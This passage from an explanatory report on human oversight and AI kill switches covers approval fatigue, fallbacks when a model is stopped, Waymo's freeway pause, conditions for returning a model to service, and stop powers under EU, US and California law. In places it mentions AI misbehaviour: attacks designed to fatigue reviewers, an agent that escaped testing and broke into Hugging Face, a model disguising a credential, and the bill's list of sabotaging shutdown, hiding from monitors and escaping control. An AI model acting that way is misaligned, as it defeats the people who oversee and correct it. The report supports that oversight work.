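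Going by these rates, asking for approval more often may make an agent less safe. Suppose the shop's agent takes 320 actions in a shift, four of them harmful, and the operator has to approve every one. If the operator catches 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they stop about 28 of the 400 harmful actions in a hundred shifts. If software instead sends the operator only the 40 actions it rates riskiest in each shift, and these include three of the four harmful ones, the operator stops about 51. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that agents are safest when they ask about fewer than all of their actions.

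Both results in the example are terrible, so the shop shouldn't rely on approvals as its main protection. A payment limit or an automatic check has to stop most of the harm, and the operator should see what is left.

Even attentive people disagree about what is dangerous. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some "missed" dangers are therefore differences of opinion, and written examples of what the organization considers harmful would reduce those differences.

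An attacker could also tire the operator on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause it or to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries. If a console suddenly produces 200 trivial requests, someone should treat the surge as suspicious.

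People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only about 3% of its individual prompts. Users may have rejected plans simply as a matter of taste, so this doesn't show that they notice danger in them. It does suggest that an operator will think harder about one question, such as "May this agent change the payment settings today?", than about 40 separate commands.

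Experienced users rely less on step-by-step approval. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. For users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, and their rate of interrupting the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. But people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the figures don't show how one person changes. An interruption also isn't necessarily correct.

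### What carries over to a risk console

As with pilots, operators' skills probably fade, in their case the ability to read a session, recognise which fault it shows and choose between a halt and a rollback. An operator who is out of practice can still stop the refund agent, because that only takes pressing a button, whereas a pilot who takes over from an autopilot has to fly the plane. The half-hour limit on attention should apply to any screen that hardly changes.

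The size of the effects is much less certain. Most of the older experiments used simulated vehicles or plants and tested one person working alone. Their sessions were too short to show how a year with few incidents affects an operator's knowledge. Operators on a console team can also consult each other, which may catch errors or may lead each person to assume that the other has checked.

The newer studies are closer in subject, but their participants were using an agent to finish a task and checked its work along the way, whereas checking is a console operator's whole job. Two-thirds of the tasks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had a fault, but perhaps one console session in 100,000 is dangerous, so operators would probably be less alert. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies with artificial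 checking tasks or conceptual argument, and that work on what people do in real settings has only begun.

These studies include no observations of operators using an AI risk console during a real incident. A company that runs such a console could collect better evidence by recording how long its operators take to diagnose a fault in their first month and again after a year with few incidents.

### Practice, reasons and time at the controls

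Bainbridge's first remedy is to rely less on the operator. When stopping is simple and causes little disruption, the machine should do it automatically, so the operator can apply their skill to working out what went wrong.

That skill needs practice on realistic cases. Bainbridge thought that simple pictures could teach people to recognise faults that show on a steady control panel, but that faults that develop over time need a moving simulator. For the shop, this means a minute-by-minute replay of the morning of version 15, in which the operator decides when to stop and what to restore. Unlike a technical drill, which times the stop command, this exercise tests the operator's judgement. No simulator can contain a fault that nobody has thought of, so the exercises should teach general habits, such as stopping payments before looking for the cause.

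Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had really performed. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Everyone got this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

A recent failure also seems to make people more alert, though briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few to measure how fast alertness fades. If it does fade that quickly, a drill every few months can maintain operators' skills but cannot keep them alert, so the console still needs good alarms.

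Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can avoid this loss of trust by planting bad refund sessions in the queue without altering the console's readings. It should tell the staff beforehand that it does this, and soon afterwards which sessions it planted.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving reasons with each alert helps operators. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. With the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

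The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

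A console should therefore give reasons the operator can check. The message "Refunds are high because of a coat recall" encourages the operator to agree without checking. A better message is "Refunds are high; 26 of the last 30 are for coats; open the recall notice", because the operator knows where to look and will see immediately that the explanation is unsupported if there is no notice. This wording follows from the findings, but nobody has tested it on a console.

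Periods of manual control have the longest history and the least direct evidence. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The meta-analysis supports this indirectly, since the losses were greatest where the machine chose the action. To keep its operator in practice with the console, a shop could hand over some of the console's own work, which would make more sense than having the operator pay refunds by hand for an hour. If the console handles 200 faults a year, it could pass every tenth one to the operator, pausing the session first so that the delay does no harm. The operator would then diagnose 20 extra faults a year, many of them easy.

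The console should hide its diagnosis until the operator has written down their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. If the operator sees each recommendation first and tends to accept it during the trial in which the shop compares the console's recommendations with the operator's actions, the console will score well even when both are wrong, and the shop will give it more freedom because of that score. The paper describes a similar loop in training, where an AI system learns from the approvals of people who have stopped checking.

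Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them, and keeping up their knowledge of the underlying work. They draw these measures from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them on people who supervise agents. The shop could easily try rotation. An operator who spends one week in four at the refund desk gets a rest from the screen and sees what customers are sending back.

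## What takes over when the model is off, and when may it return?

An operator who takes regular turns at the refund desk can also pay refunds by hand while the agent is off. Customers hardly notice a short delay, so the shop can nearly always switch the agent off safely. Other systems prevent harm while they run, and stopping one exposes people to that harm.

*An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article by the security software vendor Indusface, gives the example of a bank whose model flags suspicious transactions. If the model starts blocking honest customers, switching it off ends the wrongful blocks but also lets fraud through. The bank needs another way to screen payments, such as an earlier model, fixed rules or human reviewers.

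Under the June 2026 draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, banks should have kill-switch arrangements for their AI models and fallbacks in case a model fails, becomes unavailable or gets worse. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, the final version came out on December 3 and includes the power to suspend or deactivate a model.

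### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one in which a system can wait for repair with its model off without causing serious harm. Which state is safe depends on what the model does.

Some models only advise. If a model marks possible tumours on scans for a radiologist, the safe state is to give no advice, provided the radiologist knows the model is off. An unmarked scan looks the same whether the model found nothing or never ran, so the screen has to show whether the model ran. The hospital may also have to allow more time for each scan.

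Switching off a model that makes decisions, such as the bank's, has no neutral result, because each payment must still be approved, refused or held. Approving them all lets fraud through, refusing them all leaves customers unable to pay, and holding them all only delays the decision. The bank can set a different default for each kind of payment. It might approve small payments to familiar shops but hold a large first transfer to a new account until someone has checked it.

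When a model controls a machine's movement, switching the model off suddenly may be the most dangerous option. A driverless car in the fast lane keeps moving after its software stops. It is usually safe once it is parked away from traffic, and it needs working controls to get there. The operator can let the car finish its trip and block the next one, or a separate, simpler controller can bring it to the roadside. A fail-closed console for such a car has to start the move to the roadside as well as switch off the model.

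### Choosing a fallback

The entries in this table are rough estimates for a service like the bank's.

| Fallback | How soon it can start | How much it can handle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Minutes with trained staff on duty, otherwise days or weeks | Little | A growing backlog, and mistakes by tired or unpractised staff |
| Fixed rules | Seconds, if staff have kept them up to date | Almost any amount | Fraud that fits none of the rules |
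| A simpler model | Seconds to minutes, if it is already running | Almost any amount | More errors, especially in unusual cases |
| An earlier version | Minutes to a day | Usually as much as the current version | The same fault, or no knowledge of recent kinds of fraud |
| Another provider's model | Minutes if the bank has connected and tested it, otherwise weeks | As much as the contract allows | Different behaviour from the model it replaces |

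After a bad update, an earlier version that staff have checked is often the best choice, but it won't help if the fault is in the data. Suppose a supplier changes its country codes and every foreign shop looks unfamiliar. The current model, the earlier version and a rival's model would all receive the same wrong codes. A crude rule based only on the payment amount would still work. The bank should therefore have at least one fallback that doesn't rely on the same data as the model.

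Two providers can also share a weakness, for example if both run their models in the same cloud. If a popular provider fails, its customers may all turn to the same few competitors at once. Under the Indian draft, banks should consider the risk of depending on only a few model providers and the chance that a provider's update will change how a model behaves.

Fixed emergency rules also need checking, because a rule written three years ago may block a kind of payment that has since become common. The Reserve Bank of India's draft includes "decision-based rules" in its definition of a model when they have a material effect on decisions. A bank that followed the draft would have to list its emergency rules in its inventory and have someone independent validate them.

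### Staff who can handle a tenth of the work

Suppose the bank's model screens 10,000 transfers a day and its staff can check 1,000, which takes about ten people at four minutes a check. If the bank switches the model off and holds every transfer until someone has checked it, the backlog grows by 9,000 a day and reaches 27,000 after three days.

The backlog also remains after the model is repaired. If the model can process only the 10,000 transfers that arrive each day, staff must clear the backlog alone, which takes 27 days. If it can process 12,000, the model and staff together clear 3,000 old transfers a day and finish in nine days. A bank that plans to hold work during a stop therefore needs spare capacity afterwards.

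Few customers would wait that long for a transfer, so the bank has to let most transfers through and choose which to check. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 are fraudulent, at an average of €1,000 each. If the staff check 1,000 at random and recognise 80% of the frauds among them, they catch four. If a simple rule instead selects large first transfers to new accounts, and these include 30 of the frauds, the staff catch 24 at the same rate.

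Now suppose a bad update has made the model block 1,500 honest customers a day, which costs the bank €20 per customer in phone calls and lost goodwill. The model still catches 45 of the 50 frauds. The table leaves out wages and the cost of short delays.

| What the bank does | Fraud losses a day | Cost of wrongful blocks a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty model on | €5,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 |
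| Switches it off with no fallback | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
| Switches it off; staff check 1,000 transfers at random | €46,000 | €0 | €46,000 |
| Switches it off; staff check the 1,000 that the rule selects | €26,000 | €0 | €26,000 |
| Returns to an earlier version that catches 40 frauds and wrongly blocks 50 customers | €10,000 | €1,000 | €11,000 |

The bank is better off leaving the faulty model on if it has no fallback, but it should switch the same model off if a rule and ten trained people can take over. A customer who can't pay for medicine suffers more than €20 of harm, so the bank should consider more than money. Fraud may also rise once criminals notice the weaker screening, so a fallback that is good enough for a day may be too weak for a month.

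### Waymo's freeway pause

Sometimes the best fallback is to keep the same system running but limit it to easier conditions. On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

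Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Sataua reported for Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It limited the halt to one operating condition, freeway driving, and kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. It also continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

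The fallback was ready because Waymo's city service already ran every day, but it was slower. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that freeways had shortened some journeys near San Francisco that used to take 45 minutes or more than an hour, and that passengers would pay more for the longer routes.

This kind of halt is safe only if the fault does little harm in the conditions where the system still operates. City streets also have roadworks, but traffic there is slower and a car can usually stop more safely. The regulator restricted only freeway driving, and Waymo said its service on surface streets remained safe.

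Even this narrow halt may have made some passengers less safe. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If that also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to a taxi with a human driver are at greater risk. But Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on other roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The average is also a poor guide to the danger to a road crew behind a line of cones, so the pause was reasonable.

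### When nobody dares to press the switch

O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder as customers came to depend on a model. The organisation that uses the model can also come to depend on it, through decisions that each make sense at the time. The bank's model works well for a year, so most of the reviewers move to other jobs. Nobody updates the old rules. Cheap screening lets the bank accept more transfers, and another department starts using the model's scores to set credit limits. By the third year, switching the model off would disrupt two departments, and too few reviewers are left to screen the transfers themselves.

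On the earlier figures, a bank with ten reviewers and a good rule should switch the model off once it wrongly blocks more than 1,050 customers a day (€26,000 less €5,000, divided by €20). With no fallback, stopping the model makes financial sense only above 2,250 wrongful blocks a day, so the operator would have fewer occasions to use the button.

Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, a data-protection company, told Indusface that many organisations may be confident they can switch off an AI application but not be prepared for the disruption that follows. The bank can find out whether it can keep working without the model by rehearsing an outage, since testing the stop command shows only whether the model stops.

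The bank could start the rehearsal by sending 5% of its transfers to the fallback for an hour, and later send all of them for a day. The model can keep running in the background, recording its decisions without blocking any transfers. If it rates a transfer as almost certainly fraudulent, a reviewer can step in. Afterwards, staff can compare the two sets of decisions and count the frauds that the fallback missed. Indusface recommends rehearsing for faulty outputs, corrupted data, model updates and supplier outages, and measuring how long recovery takes. It gives no figures for how well such rehearsals work.

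Retained staff are useful only if they have time for the extra work and stay in practice. If ten reviewers already spend all day on transfers the model flags, they can't take on another 1,000 when it stops unless the bank has decided what work they will drop. They should also review some ordinary transfers while the model is running because, as Bainbridge warned, skills fade without use. Under the Indian draft, customers who deal with an AI system should be able to ask for a person instead, and a bank that offers this has a daily reason to keep trained staff.

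Under the draft, a bank's contract with a model supplier should include continuity and exit arrangements, along with enough technical documentation to validate the model. The bank would also want to keep its own copies of past cases, instructions and test results, since switching to a new supplier's model requires all of them. But the right to leave a supplier is little help in an emergency if moving takes six months. Sending 1% of the work to a second provider throughout the year costs something, but it keeps the connection working and gives staff a record of how the other model behaves. Some Indian start-ups built around AI already use more than one model, according to an investor Indusface interviewed.

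A small business may reasonably skip the second provider. The shop's web form and refund desk are enough if somebody tests them occasionally.

### Conditions for return

Waymo had already returned to freeways once that year. After similar incidents in May, it paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled its software because federal regulators had found that the system did not recognise freeway construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on July 30 that the cars would return within days, with software updated to handle closures and construction better. Waymo restored the service gradually, but in November the cars drove into closed lanes again, which the regulator said happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*,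 reported another recall on November 21.

The model therefore needs more than an update and a gradual return. The first condition for its return should be that someone has found the cause of the failures and can explain how it produced them. The bank could accept "the supplier changed its country codes on Monday" as a cause, but not "the model was behaving oddly and now seems fine". If nobody can find the cause, the bank might let the model recommend blocks to a reviewer but not impose them.

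Next, staff replay the cases that went wrong. The repaired model should approve the legitimate transfers it blocked before and still catch the known frauds. Engineers may unintentionally fit the repair to the examples they see, so the bank should keep some of the failed cases from them until the end. Staff should also test new variations, because a car that handles every closure from May may still fail when a road crew arranges its cones differently.

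The repaired model then has to pass the full set of safety tests, like any new version. Under the Indian draft, a bank should define in advance which changes are material, and a material change restarts validation and approval. Having the definition ready prevents an argument during an expensive outage about whether the repair is too small to need testing. The people who validate the model should be independent of those who develop, own or use it.

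A named person should approve the return and record the reasons. That person should be chosen with care, because a manager whose department loses money every hour has a motive to reopen early. For high-risk models, the draft gives approval to the risk committee of the bank's board. It also allows up to three months to submit a finished validation report to the committee or its delegate. A bank that took the full three months would need a fallback that could last that long, and ten people working overtime could not. The bank should arrange a faster route for urgent repairs in advance.

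California's regulator has set conditions but no date for Waymo's return to freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Setting conditions is better than a fixed suspension of, say, 60 days, which could end before the fault is fixed.

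Finally, traffic should return to the model in steps, with the fallback still running and a stop ready. The bank might give the model 5% of transfers on the first day, then 25%, then all of them. The bad update wrongly blocked 15% of transfers, so if the repair had failed, about 75 of the first 500 transfers would be wrongly blocked, and staff would notice during the morning. The bank should decide in advance how many wrongful blocks in a day, perhaps ten, will send all transfers back to the fallback without further discussion.

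The first steps of any staged release can miss rare faults. If a robotaxi meets an unusual closure once in 50,000 freeway trips, there is about a 90% chance that a first step of 5,000 trips will include none. Simulated closures and test drives with a specialist at the wheel have to supply these rare cases.

The bank should keep the backlog out of these steps, because a sudden load of held transfers could slow the model down or hide a fault among unusual cases. Once the model is stable, staff can use it to recheck the transfers that the fallback let through, starting with the most recent, where the bank has the best chance of recovering the money. The reviewers should stay until the model has handled all the traffic through a period that includes a busy day, such as the day most customers are paid.

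## Who may order a stop, and what does the law require?

The bank needs a named manager's approval before it puts its model back into use. Permission to stop a system should usually be much easier to get, because a late stop tends to do more harm than a mistaken one. Companies also have to settle beforehand who may order a stop. Kahana told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work, and Nitzberg pointed out that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

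### One approval or two

Suppose two people must approve every stop, and reaching the second takes 20 minutes on average. Version 15 of the refund agent overpays by €4,400 an hour, so the delay costs the shop about €1,470 for each real fault. A mistaken one-hour stop costs €60. To pay for itself, the second approval would have to prevent about 24 mistaken stops for every real fault. That is hardly plausible, so anyone on call should be able to stop refunds alone.

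The bank's figures support requiring a second approval before stopping a model. Its fallback loses €26,000 a day to fraud and a healthy model loses €5,000, so a mistaken two-hour stop costs €1,750. Stopping the faulty model saves €9,000 a day, so waiting 20 minutes for the second approval costs €125. A second approval is worthwhile if it prevents at least one mistaken stop for every 14 real faults.

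However, the calculation covers only wrongful blocks. If the model were sending customers' account details to strangers, 20 minutes would be far too long. The bank could let one person switch the model off at once, while the console calls a second person to confirm or end the stop. If nobody answers, the model should stay off.

The shop might divide authority like this:

| Action | Who may order it | Second person |
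|---|---|---|
| Halt one session | The console or anyone on call | None |
| Suspend refunds or take the agent offline | Anyone on call | The payments manager reviews the stop within an hour |
| Roll back | An engineer on call | A colleague checks the target version and every server |
| Restore the agent after a serious fault | The payments manager | Someone who didn't write the repair confirms the tests |

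An operator who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait for more evidence before ordering a stop. The organization should promise in writing not to punish stops made in good faith, and use the log to find careless or malicious ones.

The shop has no authority over its provider unless their contract gives it some. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors. A useful clause would name an emergency contact, set a maximum time for suspending the customer's service, and require the provider to tell the shop when it withdraws a model.

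### What AI companies have promised

A provider mostly decides for itself whether to withdraw a model from all its customers. The big developers publish safety frameworks that cover this, and Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain an explicit promise. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would replace a released model with a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards and the company couldn't supply even temporary ones. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy relied more on public risk reports and goals than on fixed commitments.

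Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 deals mainly with approval before release. It also includes an aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced.

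These arrangements suit decisions that take days, but they don't identify who can withdraw a model in an overnight emergency. Carlucci and colleagues found this gap in the published frameworks. The frameworks concern extreme dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, so a provider could keep running a model that overpays refunds without violating any framework. A company can also rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did.

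### The duty to stop in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, turns some of these choices into duties. Its strictest rules apply to systems it lists as "high-risk", such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent is not on the list. Neither is the bank's fraud model, because the Act makes an exception for fraud detection. But if another department uses the model's scores to set people's credit limits, that use is probably high-risk.

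Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit, so the provider has to decide both for each product. For a credit-scoring system, the button might send every application to a human reviewer.

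Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The second check matters because a wrong match could lead to an arrest. Article 14 doesn't require a second person for a stop, which is the same asymmetry as in the shop's rules.

Article 20 applies once the system is on the market. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers, even if no one has been hurt. Restoring an earlier version could count as a correction if that version complies. "Withdraw" is narrower here than taking a model offline, because it means only preventing further supply. Recalling or disabling the system applies to systems that customers already have.

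Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that even following those instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. For example, a bank that found its credit model rejecting nearly everyone from one district would have to stop using it while the provider investigated.

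None of these three duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act also gives public authorities power to order a stop. For high-risk systems, a national authority will be able to demand correction, withdrawal or recall within a maximum of 15 working days, and to impose restrictions itself if the company fails to act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall them. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These procedures were designed for product safety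 cases that take weeks or months, and would be slow against an agent that is breaking into computers.

### The kill function for trading firms

EU firms that trade by algorithm have had to keep a working kill switch since January 2018. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires them to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges they are connected to. They must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind every order. Under Article 2, their compliance staff must have direct access to the switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

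The rule leaves the decision to the firm, which can act on a suspicion. A separate regulation also gives exchanges a kill switch, which they can use to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm.

The rule works well as law because an unexecuted order is easy to define, and an exchange knows exactly which ones it holds. An agent's next action, however, could be almost anything, and it may go through a company that doesn't know the agent exists. The rule also doesn't undo completed trades, so it would not have recovered the shares Knight Capital had already bought.

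Lawmakers could still borrow from it for agents whose actions wait in a queue. They could require a company to be able to cancel all of its agents' pending payments, emails and code changes at once, and to identify the agent and version behind each one. An inspector could test that in an afternoon, while testing whether a system can reach a "safe state" would be much harder.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

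As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal law gave officials specific power to shut down a commercial AI model. The most detailed proposal is a House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, so ordinary deployers needn't worry.

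Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. When the federal government writes the detailed rules, it would also have to consider milder steps, including slowing a model, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version (rollback).

The power to give orders would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

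- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

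The second kind sets a very high bar, but the others require no damage at all. A model that millions of people use probably pursues some unintended goal every day. If a released model disguised a credential, as in the case OpenAI described in July, that would arguably be concealment. The Secretary might therefore almost always have grounds for an order, and the main limit would be that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require a judge to approve an order beforehand.

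After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this, such as by audit or inspection, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week before the Secretary had to respond. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

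A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. The fine alone might not persuade a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, because that model brings in over $20 million a day. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident, but OpenAI's escaped agent in September ran for less than three hours. Even if officials heard sooner from victims or the press, the company would nearly always have to make the first stop itself. A federal order would be more useful for keeping a system off or for dealing with a company that won't act.

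The bill might also miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. A lawyer could answer that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. It would be harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he has also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

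Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control the House, with Lieu as their fourth-ranking member, which should make it easier to reintroduce the bill.

Two other bills also propose kill switches. Rep. Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues cite Senate bill 5417 among other kill-switch proposals. They distinguish between requiring companies to have a switch and authorising officials to order its use, and only some of the proposals do the second.

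### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026 gave nobody the power to order a company to stop a model. It told state agencies to draw up proposals and to speed up two new laws on independent auditors of AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced four advisers and listed a mandatory emergency shutoff among the ideas under consideration.

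The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as the Lost Coast Outpost reported in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

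The advisers also want developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. Current California law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is better than a written assurance. But independent auditors may be reluctant to fail a developer that pays them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The advisers suggest the state consider assigning auditors itself.

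The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce new bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could still limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would as introduced bar states from adding new substantive obligations on audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revision on November 19 that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do.

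| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate to enforce the Act | EU courts |
| EU trading rule | In force | The trading firm itself | Its own judgement in an emergency | No outside approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
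| California's recommendations | No bill yet | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Left to the legislature |

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The main argument for giving the state power to order a stop is that a company which keeps a dangerous model running may not bear most of the harm. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July test and had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Vermeer also expects competitive disadvantage to deter companies from using a kill switch, and an order that applied to every company with the same fault would remove that disadvantage. Newsom's office argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, and cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments.

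A serious objection is that a government could misuse the power, for example against a company whose chatbot criticised it, or threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. The Kill Switch Act requires three senior officials to be involved, but this is a weak protection because all three serve the same president. A judge's review within two or three days would help more, as would an order that expired unless the court renewed it. Lawmakers could also narrow the bill's list of grounds. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is quite precise about who would give the order, but its broad definition of an incident leaves open when a shutdown would be justified.

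An order could also do more damage than the model. Officials might shut down a model because one agent was attacking a company, and also disable hospital software that used the same model. The bill requires the government to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. It doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders, though they must be proportionate. A safer law would make officials check which essential services depend on the model and whether they have a fallback. There may be no time to find this out in an emergency, so companies would need to keep a list of those services and their fallbacks ready.

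Officials may also know too little to choose the right stop. The company's engineers can usually answer the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues pose better than officials can. An order could name the result, such as "no further connections from this model to outside networks within one hour", and let the company choose the method. That doesn't work if the company's engineers can't stop the model, or if the controls belong to a cloud company that the order doesn't cover.

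California's version addresses more of these objections because the state would step in only after a company had refused to act. It would need a short deadline, since a company could otherwise spend days discussing what to do without formally refusing.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on September 14 that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The remark in the headline ends "created in the US", and its point is that a country gains little from stopping its own AI if the most powerful systems are built elsewhere. This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to control superintelligent AI, but a much weaker one against a power to suspend a faulty service within Britain. A British order could make a provider cut off British customers, even though the model would keep running in an American data centre.

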